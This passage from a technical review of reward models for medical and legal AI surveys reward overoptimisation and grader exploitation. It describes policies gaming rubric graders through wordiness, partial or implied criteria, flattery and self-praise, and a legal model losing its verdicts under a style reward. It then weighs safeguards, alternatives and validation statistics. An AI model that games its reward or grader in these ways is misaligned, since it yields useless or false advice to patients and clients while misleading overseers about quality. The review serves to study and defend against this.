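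Later work showed that the problem doesn't require a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two similar methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. The policies summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the results. Quality again rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted this pattern well. When this movement was loosely constrained, the policies often performed best after training on a quarter of the data.

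A policy trained this way also implies a score for every answer, so Rafailov and colleagues could check how accurately each policy ranked preference pairs. Among models of the same size, this accuracy had no visible relationship with the quality of the summaries. They also tried correcting for length, a common shortcut to a higher score, but overoptimisation persisted and may have got worse.

### A legal reward based on style

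*Better Call Reward* provides the clearest legal example. It trained Qwen3-8B with a deliberately crude reward, a weighted sum of the number of citations (weight 1.0), the number of legal terms (0.7) and the length of the answer (0.3). The reward did not depend on whether the answer was correct. Nobody would use this reward in a real product, so the experiment shows how a policy can exploit a bad reward but not how often a reasonable one would fail.

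The questions came from 16 legal tasks with yes-or-no answers, such as whether a statement counts as hearsay. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 0.500 (chance level) to 0.072. The whole fall came from answers missing the required "yes" or "no" line at the end. Before training, 90.0% of answers ended with that line, compared with 10.9% afterwards. The average answer also grew from 107 words to 193, and answers contained about ten times as many citations and legal terms.

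The paper's title calls this "strategic abstention," but the model may have run out of space. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, usually fewer than 200 words. The reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, and the instructions put the verdict last. In the second half of training, answers averaged 250 tokens, so the limit probably cut off many verdicts. The experiment can't distinguish this from a learned reluctance to answer. Either way, the model raised its reward by giving answers that were useless to a client.

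It's also unclear whether the model's legal reasoning suffered. After training, 65.7% of the verdicts it gave were correct, up from 55.6% before. But it gave only about 35 verdicts, and on a smaller test set the share correct fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, which was one verdict out of five.

Two of the researchers' checks failed to detect the problem. One scored how lawyerly an answer looked, but the score depended almost entirely on length. The reward was already making answers longer, so the score reached its maximum and stopped being informative. The other checked whether citations had a plausible form. All 12 case names extracted from the trained model's answers passed, including "Bowers v. Hardy", which resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Only a search of a case-law database could show which cases exist.

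A reward for correct answers would help if it were large enough. Under the style reward, a bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1, while a typical answer late in training, which was long and useless, scored about 1.0. With a bonus of less than about 2 for being right, the short correct answer would still score lower than the long one. The same calculation applies to any composed reward that adds a small score for medical or legal correctness to a large score for style.

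### Medical rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied a much more realistic reward in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts, each with its own rubric. A language model graded every answer, and the reward was the weighted share of rubric criteria it marked as met. They compared a weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the grades but was not used in training.

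| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Criteria wrongly marked as met before training | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected | 39% at first, 65% by the end | 15–21% throughout |
| Best score on HealthBench | 0.293, then falling | 0.316, at the end of training |

With the weaker grader, the reward kept rising, but the panel's scores soon levelled off. By the end, the panel unanimously rejected about two-thirds of the criteria that the policy had just begun to earn credit for. On HealthBench, the policy's score peaked and then lost a quarter of its gain. Policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters exploited the grader in the same way.

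Before training, the weaker grader gave wrong credit about twice as often as the stronger one on medical criteria, and nearly four times as often on a parallel set of science questions. Over the four training runs, policies trained against the weaker grader received about seven times as much wrong credit as those trained against the stronger one. A grader's error rate on ordinary answers can therefore greatly understate how many errors a policy will exploit.

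Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the cases where the grader wrongly gave credit into three groups of similar size. In the first, the answer met only part of a criterion. For example, it might mention the overlapping acetaminophen but not the risk to the liver, when the criterion requires both. In the second, the grader credited something that the answer only implied. In the third, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other ways to exploit a grader, including flattery, self-praise and wordiness, and presents a testbed where researchers can plant a known bias in the grader and study how models learn to exploit it during training.

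A better grader can't fix a poor rubric. When the panel of three models used the rubrics, it preferred the medical answers of the policy trained with the stronger grader to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original model's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

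The rubrics may have encouraged this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 8.6% depended on whether claims were true or on leaving something out. A policy could therefore raise its reward by adding material, and in this run the answers became longer and contained more false claims. HealthBench scores kept rising, so a hospital that relied on HealthBench alone could have missed the increase in false claims. The scores perhaps rose because about three-quarters of HealthBench's rubric weight also rewards what an answer contains.

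The panel consists of models, so it may have its own errors, and the researchers ran each configuration only once. But the panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders usually agree with each other, and the results were similar for medicine and science.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

The standard safeguard is the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. If this penalty is k times the KL divergence, Rafailov and colleagues give the policy that training aims for as

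new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score / k)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Return to the policy that gives dangerous answers 2% of the time, and suppose the judge scores them exactly 1 point above all the safe ones. With k = 0.5, the dangerous share rises to 13%, and with k = 0.2, to 75%. A larger k keeps the share lower, but it holds back a genuinely excellent answer just as much as a dangerous one with the same score.

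Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping the training early. It did not improve the gold score a policy could reach at a given distance from its starting point, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. *Better Call Reward* used a weak penalty throughout training, but accuracy on a set of 84 questions still fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476.

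If the penalty mostly amounts to stopping early, the developer needs to know when to stop. The reward doesn't show this, because with the weaker medical grader it was highest at or near the end of training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less probable those answers would be without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, it stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The method needs a rubric for each test prompt, which a reward model with a scoring head doesn't otherwise require.

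### Using several judges

Another safeguard is to score each answer with several reward models (an ensemble). The developer can use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. Suppose three models give a safe answer 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and a dangerous one 2.0, 1.8 and −1.0. The dangerous answer has the higher average (0.93 against 0.90), but the safe one wins if the developer uses the lowest score.

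Researchers who repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with ensembles found that these cautious rules almost eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-N sampling and improved performance by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, the rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance. The rules also helped when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. As in the original experiment, the researchers used a larger reward model in place of human judgment.

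Ensembles work only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges overrates 2% of answers, and the developer uses the lowest score. If their errors are independent, all three overrate only 0.0008% of answers, and the chance of finding such an answer among 64 candidates is 0.05%. But if all three share a quarter of their errors, they all overrate the same 0.5% of answers, and the chance rises to 27%. That is lower than the 73% for a single judge but still far too high for medical advice.

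Real judges share errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) found that ensembles worked better when their members had been pre-trained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Some exploits still worked on the separately pre-trained ensembles because all the reward models had similar weaknesses. In the medical experiment, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B also gave wrong credit for the same kinds of reasons, in nearly the same proportions.

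If an ensemble's judges are each made by merging the same general judge with a different medical model, they could share mistakes because they would have the same base, the same scoring head and most of what the general judge learned. Judges from different model families would be more varied, but they could still share a mistake if they learned from the same labels or the same outdated guideline. If clinicians' preferences undervalue safety, adding more judges trained on those preferences won't correct the problem.

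### Averaging the judges' weights

Running several judges on every answer takes a lot of compute. To avoid this, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) trained several reward models from the same pre-trained model and averaged their weights into one model, a method called WARM (weight averaged reward models). On a summarisation task, a policy trained against the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against a single reward model.

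WARM and DogeRM both average model weights, but for different purposes. WARM averages models that have all learned to judge, which reduces the quirks each picked up in training, while DogeRM merges in a domain model to add knowledge. A developer could combine the two by averaging several general judges and then merging the result with a medical model, though this would add no medical knowledge beyond what that model has.

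Averaging the weights leaves shared errors in place. If every judge learned to reward confident answers, the averaged model will reward them too. With an ensemble of three judges, the developer can also use large disagreements between scores to spot unusual answers that need an expert's attention. WARM loses this advantage because it produces only one score.

### Merged judges under reinforcement learning

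As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a reinforcement learning run against a reward model merged with a domain model. The DogeRM experiments stopped at best-of-16, which is a KL divergence of 1.84 from the starting policy, and the image experiments stopped at best-of-8, which is 1.20. In the invented example, quality is still rising at both points. The reported gains are therefore weak evidence of what would happen in a long training run, which can move a policy much further from its starting point.

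There are two reasons to expect problems when a policy is optimised against the merged judge. The judge's head takes in features it was never trained on, so nothing in its training limits how high it might score an unusual answer. The policy would also probably come from the same model family and share some of the judge's blind spots. But averaging might weaken some of the general judge's exploitable quirks, as it does in WARM.

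A first experiment could use grade-school mathematics problems, whose answers can be checked without doctors or lawyers. A developer could train one policy against the original LLaMA-2 judge and another against its merge with MAmmoTH, saving copies of both policies throughout training. Checking each copy's final answers would measure its true quality and show whether the merged judge's advantage lasts as the policies move away from their starting point.

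## What are the alternatives to combining models?

The main reason to merge a general judge with a medical or legal model is to save expert labour. Other methods from 2025 and 2026 also save it, and several of them, unlike merging, have published tests in medicine or law.

### Giving the judge a reference answer

The simplest method leaves the judge unchanged and puts a reference answer in its prompt. The judge then has to compare two texts, which takes less knowledge of medicine or law than working out the answer. An expert has to write or check one reference per question, but that reference can be used to score every answer to the question, whereas a preference label covers only one pair of answers. If a policy sees a question five times during training and writes eight answers each time, one reference helps to score 40 answers.

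The best controlled result comes from law, where reference answers raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on *LegalRewardBench* by 6.6 points without any training. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that references help both when a judge compares two answers and when it scores one at a time. The result for single answers matters for reinforcement learning, which usually needs a score for each answer. The paper's human labels came from general datasets such as LLMBar, so the gain may differ in size with physicians' labels.

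If nobody has written a reference answer, a search system can retrieve a guideline or statute for the judge instead. Experts then don't have to answer each question, though someone has to keep the collection of documents current. The judge also has to do more, because a guideline rarely states the right answer for a particular patient. The untrained Ministral-8B's poor results on Australian criminal law suggest that a small general model may not be able to do this.

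### Scoring against a rubric

Good advice can take several forms, and a rubric can allow for this better than a single reference answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes a rubric for each question, and a judge uses it to score the policy's answers. This produced a relative improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench over judges that simply gave each answer a rating. A 31% relative improvement would raise a score of 40 to about 52.

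Physicians can write the rubrics instead. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains policies on 4,000 of HealthBench's 5,000 cases, which come with expert-written rubrics, and tests the policies on the other 1,000. This reuses work that physicians have already done. But a hospital would need new rubrics for any specialty that HealthBench barely covers, and HealthBench would no longer be a fully independent test of the trained model.

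*HuatuoGPT-3* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) combined rubrics with questions that a program can mark. Half of its 20,000 training questions were difficult multiple-choice questions from medical exams, and the policy was rewarded for choosing the right option. For the other half, GPT-5 Chat turned published case reports into open-ended tasks and wrote up to eight criteria for each. In one task, the policy must write a referral letter for a patient with an aneurysm. The letter earns 10 points for explaining that her poor kidney function is a reason to put off a scan that uses iodinated contrast.

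They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each half separately and on both together. The policy also learned from a stronger model's answers, but only while those scored higher than its own. In the table, HealthBench scores come from physicians' rubrics, while Medbullets and MedXpertQA are multiple-choice tests scored in percent.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench | Medbullets | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
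| None (base model) | 22.1 | 30.7 | 11.7 |
| Exam answers only | 24.2 | 64.5 | 24.8 |
| Rubrics only | 63.7 | 44.8 | 12.5 |
| Both | 65.4 | 64.0 | 24.9 |

Training on rubrics alone nearly tripled the HealthBench score but barely changed the score on MedXpertQA, the harder exam. A policy can therefore get much better at writing answers that rubrics reward without getting much better at difficult medical questions. The combined run had twice as many questions as the others, which may explain its slightly higher HealthBench score.

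The largest HuatuoGPT-3 model, with 27 billion weights, shows a similar contrast. On HealthBench Professional, which tests the kinds of task clinicians bring to a chatbot, it scored 71.4, compared with 62.5 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But on MedXpertQA it scored 48.1, below GPT-6 Astra's 64.4.

Experts did very little of the work. Language models checked the rubrics against the case reports and removed 11.6% of the criteria. A senior medical student then reviewed 130 rubrics and rejected four, and a doctor made 200 judgments to test the graders. If the student's sample was typical, a set of 10,000 would contain about 300 faulty rubrics. Even the example rubric that GPT-5 Chat had to imitate seems to contain a mistake, because it deducts 8 points for the sound advice that a suspected tropical skin infection needs a confirmed diagnosis.

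Rubrics also require a judge to read every open-ended answer. The larger training runs produced roughly 600,000 answers (about 600 steps, with 128 questions per step and eight answers to each). To avoid paying for GPT-4.1 during training, Chen and colleagues trained a grader with eight billion weights to imitate it. The small grader agreed somewhat less with the doctor than GPT-4.1 did (Cohen's kappa of 0.62, against 0.72).

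GPT-4.1 also graded the HealthBench answers, so the training reward imitated the test's grader. When GPT-5 Chat regraded the answers, the trained model led the ordinary Qwen3-8B by 23.3 points, compared with 21.3 under GPT-4.1. The gain therefore doesn't seem to depend on one grader, though GPT-5 Chat wasn't fully independent either, because it wrote the training rubrics. Policies can also exploit the rubrics themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same patterns on HealthBench, but with smaller effects.

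In law, Chen and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on 10,000 multiple-choice questions instead of using rubrics. This raised its LawBench score from 41.8 to 60.8, or to 67.4 with help from a stronger model's answers. The only expert labour was in the existing answer key. But a reward based on multiple-choice answers doesn't measure how well a model drafts a contract or explains a client's options.

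### Training a judge on a few hundred labels

A developer with a few hundred expert labels can use them to adapt a general judge. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests 200 to 500 labelled examples for each new field. Geng and colleagues' physicians took 30 minutes per pair, and at that pace the labelling would take 100 to 250 hours.

The judge is based on Qwen3-14B. First, a panel of strong models compares two answers, discusses any disagreement and reaches a verdict. Qwen3-14B learns to write out this kind of discussion by itself, then improves through reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts and useful discussion. To adapt the judge to a new field, the developer has the panel discuss newly labelled pairs of answers from that field and trains a LoRA adapter on those discussions.

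Adaptation raised accuracy on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.5 points. The largest gain was on JudgeBench, from 74.5% to 77.9%, or about 22 of its 620 pairs. But Qian and colleagues simulated new fields with public datasets related to each benchmark, and used no labels from doctors or lawyers. Where a dataset had correct answers but no preference pairs, a language model wrote wrong answers to pair with them.

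Another drawback in expert fields is that the method discards every pair where the panel's verdict differs from the human label. Some of those labels will be mistakes, but others will reflect medical knowledge that the models lack, and the adapter can't learn from the discarded pairs. In the general training data, the panel matched the human label on only about 8,500 of 20,000 pairs. If the rate were the same for medical pairs, a developer would need to label nearly 1,200 to end up with 500 usable ones.

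Buckley and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that a few labels can be enough in medicine, because their adapter learned from physicians' own scores.

### Separate scores for separate qualities

Jin and colleagues object to rubric rewards because a language model has to score every answer during training, and adding a criterion means generating the rubrics again. They instead train one reward model to give a separate score for each dimension of medical quality, such as information quality or diagnostic reasoning. Experts help define the dimensions, and language models do most of the labelling. For each question, a language model writes answers of varying quality and a strong judge scores them. The best, the worst and one in between become a training example.

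The reward model represents each answer as a vector. It also turns the question and a written description of the dimension into a vector, which serves as an axis. An answer should reach further along the axis the better it is in that dimension. If the good, medium and poor answers reach distances b, m and w along the axis, the first part of the loss is

−log σ(b − m) − log σ(m − w)

This is the Bradley–Terry loss used in ordinary reward models, applied to two pairs at once. The second part of the loss has the same form, but trains the model to place better answers closer to the axis.

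The second part of the loss may make it harder to keep the scores separate. If the axes for accuracy and safety are at right angles, an answer that is excellent in both should lie far along both axes. But the further it lies along the safety axis, the further it is from the accuracy axis, and this part of the loss penalises that distance. Training could reduce the conflict by moving the two axes closer together, but then the scores would measure nearly the same thing.

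The policy trained with this reward model scored 62.7 on HealthBench and 44.7 on its hard subset, relative improvements of 45% and 85% over its base model. The policy was also fine-tuned on the best answers before reinforcement learning, so these gains don't isolate the effect of separate scores. Chen and colleagues' model with eight billion weights reached 67.2 using a single reward per answer, though its base model and training data were different.

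### Combining policies instead of judges

A developer can also train a separate policy for each field, which avoids the need for a single judge that covers them all. The medical policy might learn from rubrics and the coding policy from software tests. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) then trains a single model, the student, to imitate all of these policies.

The student writes an answer, and the specialist for that field works out how probable it would have made each possible token at every point. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. The loss at each position is a KL divergence:

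Σ p_student(v) · log(p_student(v) / p_teacher(v))

where the sum runs over the possible tokens v. Suppose an answer about the two cold medicines has reached "taking both is", and the next word can only be "safe" or "risky". The student gives these words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the medical specialist gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The loss is 0.8 × log 8 + 0.2 × log(0.2 / 0.9), or about 1.36. The student therefore gets a correction at the word that matters, whereas a reward model usually gives one score for the whole answer.

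*MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models trained this way. It also notes that most implementations choose the teacher by the prompt's field, so a question that is both legal and medical would get only one teacher.

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) claim in *MOPD* that distillation works better than merging. They trained specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering from the same starting model, then combined them in several ways. The table shows percentages, except in the last column, where 0 is the starting model's performance and 1 is the specialists'. That column also includes a second instruction-following test.

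| Model | AIME 2025 (maths) | AIME 2026 (maths) | IFBench (instructions) | SWE-bench Verified (software) | Overall, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.4 | 54.5 | 42.7 | 35.8 | 0 |
| Specialist in each field | 54.8 | 63.7 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 1 |
| Plain average of weights | 47.8 | 59.6 | 53.7 | 39.6 | 0.328 |
| Task vectors | 49.4 | 64.0 | 78.2 | 48.8 | 0.857 |
| One policy trained on all fields | 52.7 | 63.8 | 75.0 | 48.8 | 0.882 |
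| MOPD | 51.5 | 65.3 | 77.9 | 50.4 | 0.937 |

The plain average kept about a third of the specialists' gains, roughly as expected from dilution across three models. Adding task vectors worked much better and came fairly close to MOPD. MOPD's largest lead over task vectors was in mathematics, where it kept 91% of the specialist's gain, compared with 73% for task vectors. But the specialist's whole gain was only about nine points, so the difference was 1.7 points, or about one of the 60 questions in the two contests.

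Wu, Yang and colleagues found no overall advantage for distillation in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026). Unlike Ma and colleagues, they weren't testing their own method. They combined specialists in five fields, using two Qwen3 models, and averaged the results over eight benchmarks. With the smaller model, merging scored 63.7, MOPD 63.3 and joint training 62.3. With the larger model, merging scored 53.7, MOPD 53.2 and joint training 54.6.

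These averages hide larger differences between fields. On IFBench, the smaller model's specialist scored 49.0, MOPD 47.3 and the merged model 41.0. In mathematics, the merged model beat both MOPD and the specialist. Wu and colleagues explain that training in mathematics, science and code improves performance in all three fields, while following instructions has little in common with them. Their merge scaled every specialist's changes to 60%, but related specialists could probably make up for each other's losses. If judging answers has little in common with medical knowledge, a merged judge would not have this help.

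Unlike merging, distillation requires another training run, though this costs less than a fifth as much as training the specialists. Wu and colleagues recommend merging when specialists are already available and cost matters most, which is the situation DogeRM was designed for.

Distillation can also depend on shared ancestry. Ma and colleagues found that training was stable only when the teachers came from the same starting model as the student. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a variant that may help when teachers have different origins. This variant calculates how specialist training changed each teacher's predictions, then applies those changes to the student's original predictions.

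These comparisons all involved policies rather than reward models, and none covered medicine or law, so they don't show whether a merged judge would be worse than a distilled one. Distillation still requires a medical reward, because the medical specialist has to be trained with one before it can be distilled into the student. A composed reward model could provide that reward.

### When might merging be the better choice?

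Merging looks most useful to a hospital or law firm that has few expert labels, can run only small models, and can't send its data elsewhere. The organisation also needs a specialist model trained from the same base model as a good general judge. Merging requires only the model files, and the finished judge runs on the organisation's own computers.

Confidentiality may rule out judges hosted by another company, but a small open model with a reference answer or an adapter can still run locally. The training questions also don't have to be confidential. HuatuoGPT-3 learned from published case reports and exam questions, so outside models could write its rubrics without seeing a hospital's records. Confidentiality matters more if the organisation wants to train a policy on its own files.

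Merging has the clearest advantage when a developer has enough labels to test a judge but too few to train one, and no expert has time to write references or check rubrics. A developer with no labels could set λ to DogeRM's 0.35 without tuning, but couldn't tell whether the merge had helped. A few hundred labels would be enough to choose λ, but the developer could also use them to train an adapter instead of merging.

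The strongest reason not to merge is that large general judges score higher. On *LegalRewardBench*, merging would have to raise the score of the Skywork reward model built on Qwen3-8B by almost nine points to match Claude Opus 4.7. An organisation that can use a large judge, hosted or on its own hardware, has little reason to start with merging.

Nobody seems to have compared merging with these alternatives on the same medical or legal questions. A fair experiment would start with one general judge and 400 expert-labelled pairs. Researchers would merge one copy of the judge with a medical model, using the pairs to choose λ, and use the same pairs to train an adapter on a second copy. They would also test the unchanged judge, with and without reference answers, and a large general judge. Every judge would score the same new expert-labelled pairs and choose among the same policy's answers.

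The researchers should also merge the judge with a mathematics model derived from the same base model, to check whether any gain came from medical knowledge or just from better reasoning. If the adapter did as well as the medical merge, developers would have little reason to merge, because both methods would have used the same labels and the adapter is easier to remove.

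## What tests should a medical or legal reward model pass before use?

A merged judge is a new model, so the benchmark scores of the models it combines don't show how well it works. The closest published guidance on testing one is MedJUDGE, a framework for validating language models that judge medical text. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) proposed it in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* after reviewing 49 studies and finding that most had tested their judges lightly. Thirteen studies involved no human experts, and the other 36 involved a median of three. Thirty-six of the 49 studies did no bias testing, and only three used the judge as a reward model.

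MedJUDGE sorts uses into three tiers. Tier A covers research and teaching, Tier B covers work that a person verifies before any clinical use, and Tier C covers output that may directly influence care. The framework counts reward signals as "hidden judges" that need the same checks, even though a reward model never talks to a patient. A reward model for a chatbot that advises patients about medicines therefore seems to belong in Tier C. No comparable framework seems to exist for law, though several studies have checked legal judge models against lawyers.

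MedJUDGE doesn't cover merged models, so a developer would have to add steps. The table shows a plan and the support for each part.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the use, the population, the jurisdiction and the date of the rules | MedJUDGE asks for a risk tier; the rest is inference |
| 2. Build an unseen test set with several expert raters | Published guidance and practice |
| 3. Compare the merged judge with its parents and a strong general judge | Mostly inference; some studies make part of the comparison |
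| 4. Report results by specialty or task, and by severity | Published guidance and practice |
| 5. Change one thing in an answer and compare the scores | Published tests of other judges |
| 6. Retest general safety judgment | Inference from the falls in DogeRM's Safety scores |
| 7. Let the judge select and train, and have experts grade the results | Inference from experiments on overoptimisation |
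| 8. Retest after any component changes | Published guidance |

### Building the test set

The developer should first write down what the reward model is for, such as "scoring answers to adults' questions about common medicines, in one country, under the guidelines in force on 1 October 2026". Without a date, experts can't consistently label an answer about aspirin, because the advice changed between 2016 and 2022. A legal reward model also needs a rule for disputes that fall under an older law.

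The test questions should be new to the general judge, the domain model and their shared base. Public exam questions are a poor choice because a medical model may have trained on them. The answers should come from the policy that the combined model will score, because the mathematics experiments showed that large gains on benchmark pairs can shrink when one policy writes every answer.

Several experts should label each pair independently, and the developer should report how often the experts agree with each other before reporting how often the judge agrees with them. MedJUDGE recommends adding experts until each new one changes the agreement statistic by less than about 0.05, rather than setting a fixed panel size. On a small test set, chance could lead the developer to stop adding experts too early or too late. With 50 cases and 80% agreement, the agreement rate has a margin of error of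 11 percentage points.

Legal studies vary widely in how much they check. In *LexPilot*, two legal experts and a model judge assessed the same 300 items. The experts' average kappa was 0.91, and the judge's average kappa with them was 0.85. One of the tasks was simply to decide whether a consultation was complete or lacked information. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) asked three experts to score each of three outcomes in 50 cases. Their kappa was 0.613 for the risk of litigation but only 0.344 for the parties' satisfaction, so no judge could have matched all of them closely on satisfaction.

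In *AppellateGen* (2026), four experts reviewed 50 cases. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.770 for consistency with the verdict but 0.453 for consistency with the facts. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared judges with one expert on ten cases and reported confidence intervals because the sample was small. A comparison with one expert can show whether a judge resembles that person, but not whether other lawyers would agree.

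The developer should keep the pairs on which experts disagree. *MedPRMBench* accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, which excluded 1,600 of about 15,000 candidates. This rule makes the labels more consistent, but may remove cases where the physician had knowledge that the models lacked.

Disputed pairs can also be used to test whether a reward model's scores reflect uncertainty. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether an automated judge can recognise when it lacks a sufficient basis for a verdict. A reward model with a scoring head can't abstain, but the difference between its scores for two answers should at least be smaller when physicians disagree about which is better. If the difference is just as large, the reward model will push a policy strongly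 towards one side of an open question.

### How many cases are enough?

For an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

On *LegalRewardBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 82.66% on 124 writing pairs. The formula gives a margin of about 6.7 points, so its true accuracy on such pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 89%. Seven of the other 37 judges scored within that range. (The benchmark ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results, which may make the margin slightly smaller.)

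The formula fails for a perfect score, where it gives a margin of error of zero. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* instead reports Wilson intervals, which are more accurate near 0% and 100%. For a score of 82.66% on 124 pairs, the Wilson interval runs from about 75% to 88%.

Dangerous errors need a different calculation, because a developer hopes to see none. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that the test can't reasonably rule out:

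p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 / n

| Independent cases | Margin on an accuracy of 80% | Upper bound on the failure rate after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11.1 points | 5.8% |
| 100 | ±7.8 points | 3.0% |
| 300 | ±4.5 points | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | ±1.4 points | 0.1% |

A specialty can look safer than it is when few of its answers have been rated. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, clinicians found no dangerous answers among the 41 they rated in general surgery, and the paper lists it among its lowest-risk specialties. But with so few answers, the true rate could be as high as 7%. That would be worse than in reproductive health, where 3.6% of 2,084 answers were dangerous.

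These calculations also assume that the cases are independent. Pairs that share a question usually aren't, because a judge that misunderstands the question may get all of them wrong. If each question supplies m pairs and the results within a question have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of pairs is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 600 pairs from 100 questions and a correlation of ρ = 0.3 within each question, the effective sample size is 600 / 2.5 = 240, and the margin of error at 80% accuracy grows from 3.2 points to 5.1. LRB's 1,220 pairs come from only 100 questions, so its Wilson intervals, which treat pairs as independent, are probably too narrow. A developer can avoid most of the problem by collecting more questions instead of more answers to each.

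### What should the merged judge beat?

The most important test is to compare the merged model with the original general judge, since any improvement is the benefit of the merge. The developer should also prompt the domain model to judge the same pairs. If it does better than the merged model, averaging has lost some of its ability. Another test that needs no new labels is to set λ = 1, which puts the general judge's head on the domain model's layers. Accuracy near chance would suggest that the head can't use the domain model's features.

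The last comparison is with a strong general judge that has reference answers, because an organisation could use one instead of the reward model. The judge should come from a different model family than the policy, as MedJUDGE recommends for judges in general.

References alone don't make a general judge reliable. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked models' answers to a Polish legal exam with the marking criteria and the correct analysis in its prompt. It still gave higher marks than the examining committee and missed many of the weaknesses the committee had identified. The test covered only a few answers and an older model, but it shows why the comparison judge also needs checking against experts.

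Medical training can make a judge worse at catching serious errors. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) compared MedGemma 27B with its general counterpart, Gemma 3 27B, as judges of AI agents that look up results and place orders in patients' electronic records. MedGemma was worse overall at distinguishing faulty actions from correct ones, and it missed four of nine tenfold medication overdoses, while Gemma missed none.

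The overdose result rests on very few cases. Only cases on which the two judges differ can show which is better, and there were four, all in Gemma's favour. If the judges were equally good, a split that one-sided, in either direction, would happen 2 × (1/2)^4 = 12.5% of the time. Gemma's perfect score is also weak evidence of safety, because nine cases without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to 28%.

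### Specialty and severity

A single average can hide a specialty in which the judge is useless. The developer should report results separately for each specialty or legal task, with the number of cases and the margin, and do the same for each quality the judge is supposed to measure. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating a medical judge against physicians separately for every criterion. It cites a comparison of five judges with clinicians, in which even the best judge matched the human ratings on only some of eleven criteria.

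Test results should be reported separately for each level of error severity, because pairwise accuracy weights every mistake equally. Existing benchmarks offer little help with this. In *MedPRMBench*, 97.3% of the corrupted test chains fall into the top two of four severity grades, which leaves few mild errors for comparison. Ghafouri's test has the opposite problem, with only 12 of 416 faults in the highest tier.

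Both assigned severity by rule, and no clinician reviewed Ghafouri's grades. A rule can capture obvious differences, such as treating a dose ten times too high as worse than one ten times too low. Experts should set the grades for a test that decides whether patients will use a system, because the right grade may depend on the drug. A tenfold underdose of an anticoagulant could be as dangerous as an overdose of a milder drug.

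### Changing one thing in an answer

Comparing two naturally written answers shows which one the judge prefers, but not why. A more direct test is to change one detail in an answer. The score should fall if "do not take both medicines" becomes "take both medicines", but hardly change if the warning is only reworded.

Ghafouri used this method on 193 correct records of an agent's work, making 416 copies with one clinical fault each and 60 with a harmless edit, such as reordered fields. Six judges assessed each version separately. The main measure was the share of faulty copies they flagged minus the share of correct originals they flagged:

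Δ = P(flag | faulty copy) − P(flag | original)

This gives no credit to a judge that flags everything. When the judges saw only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and showed no ability to pick out faults that left the answer unchanged. A test without correct originals would have made them look useful. When the judges saw the agent's full record, including the hospital system's responses, Δ averaged 0.75.

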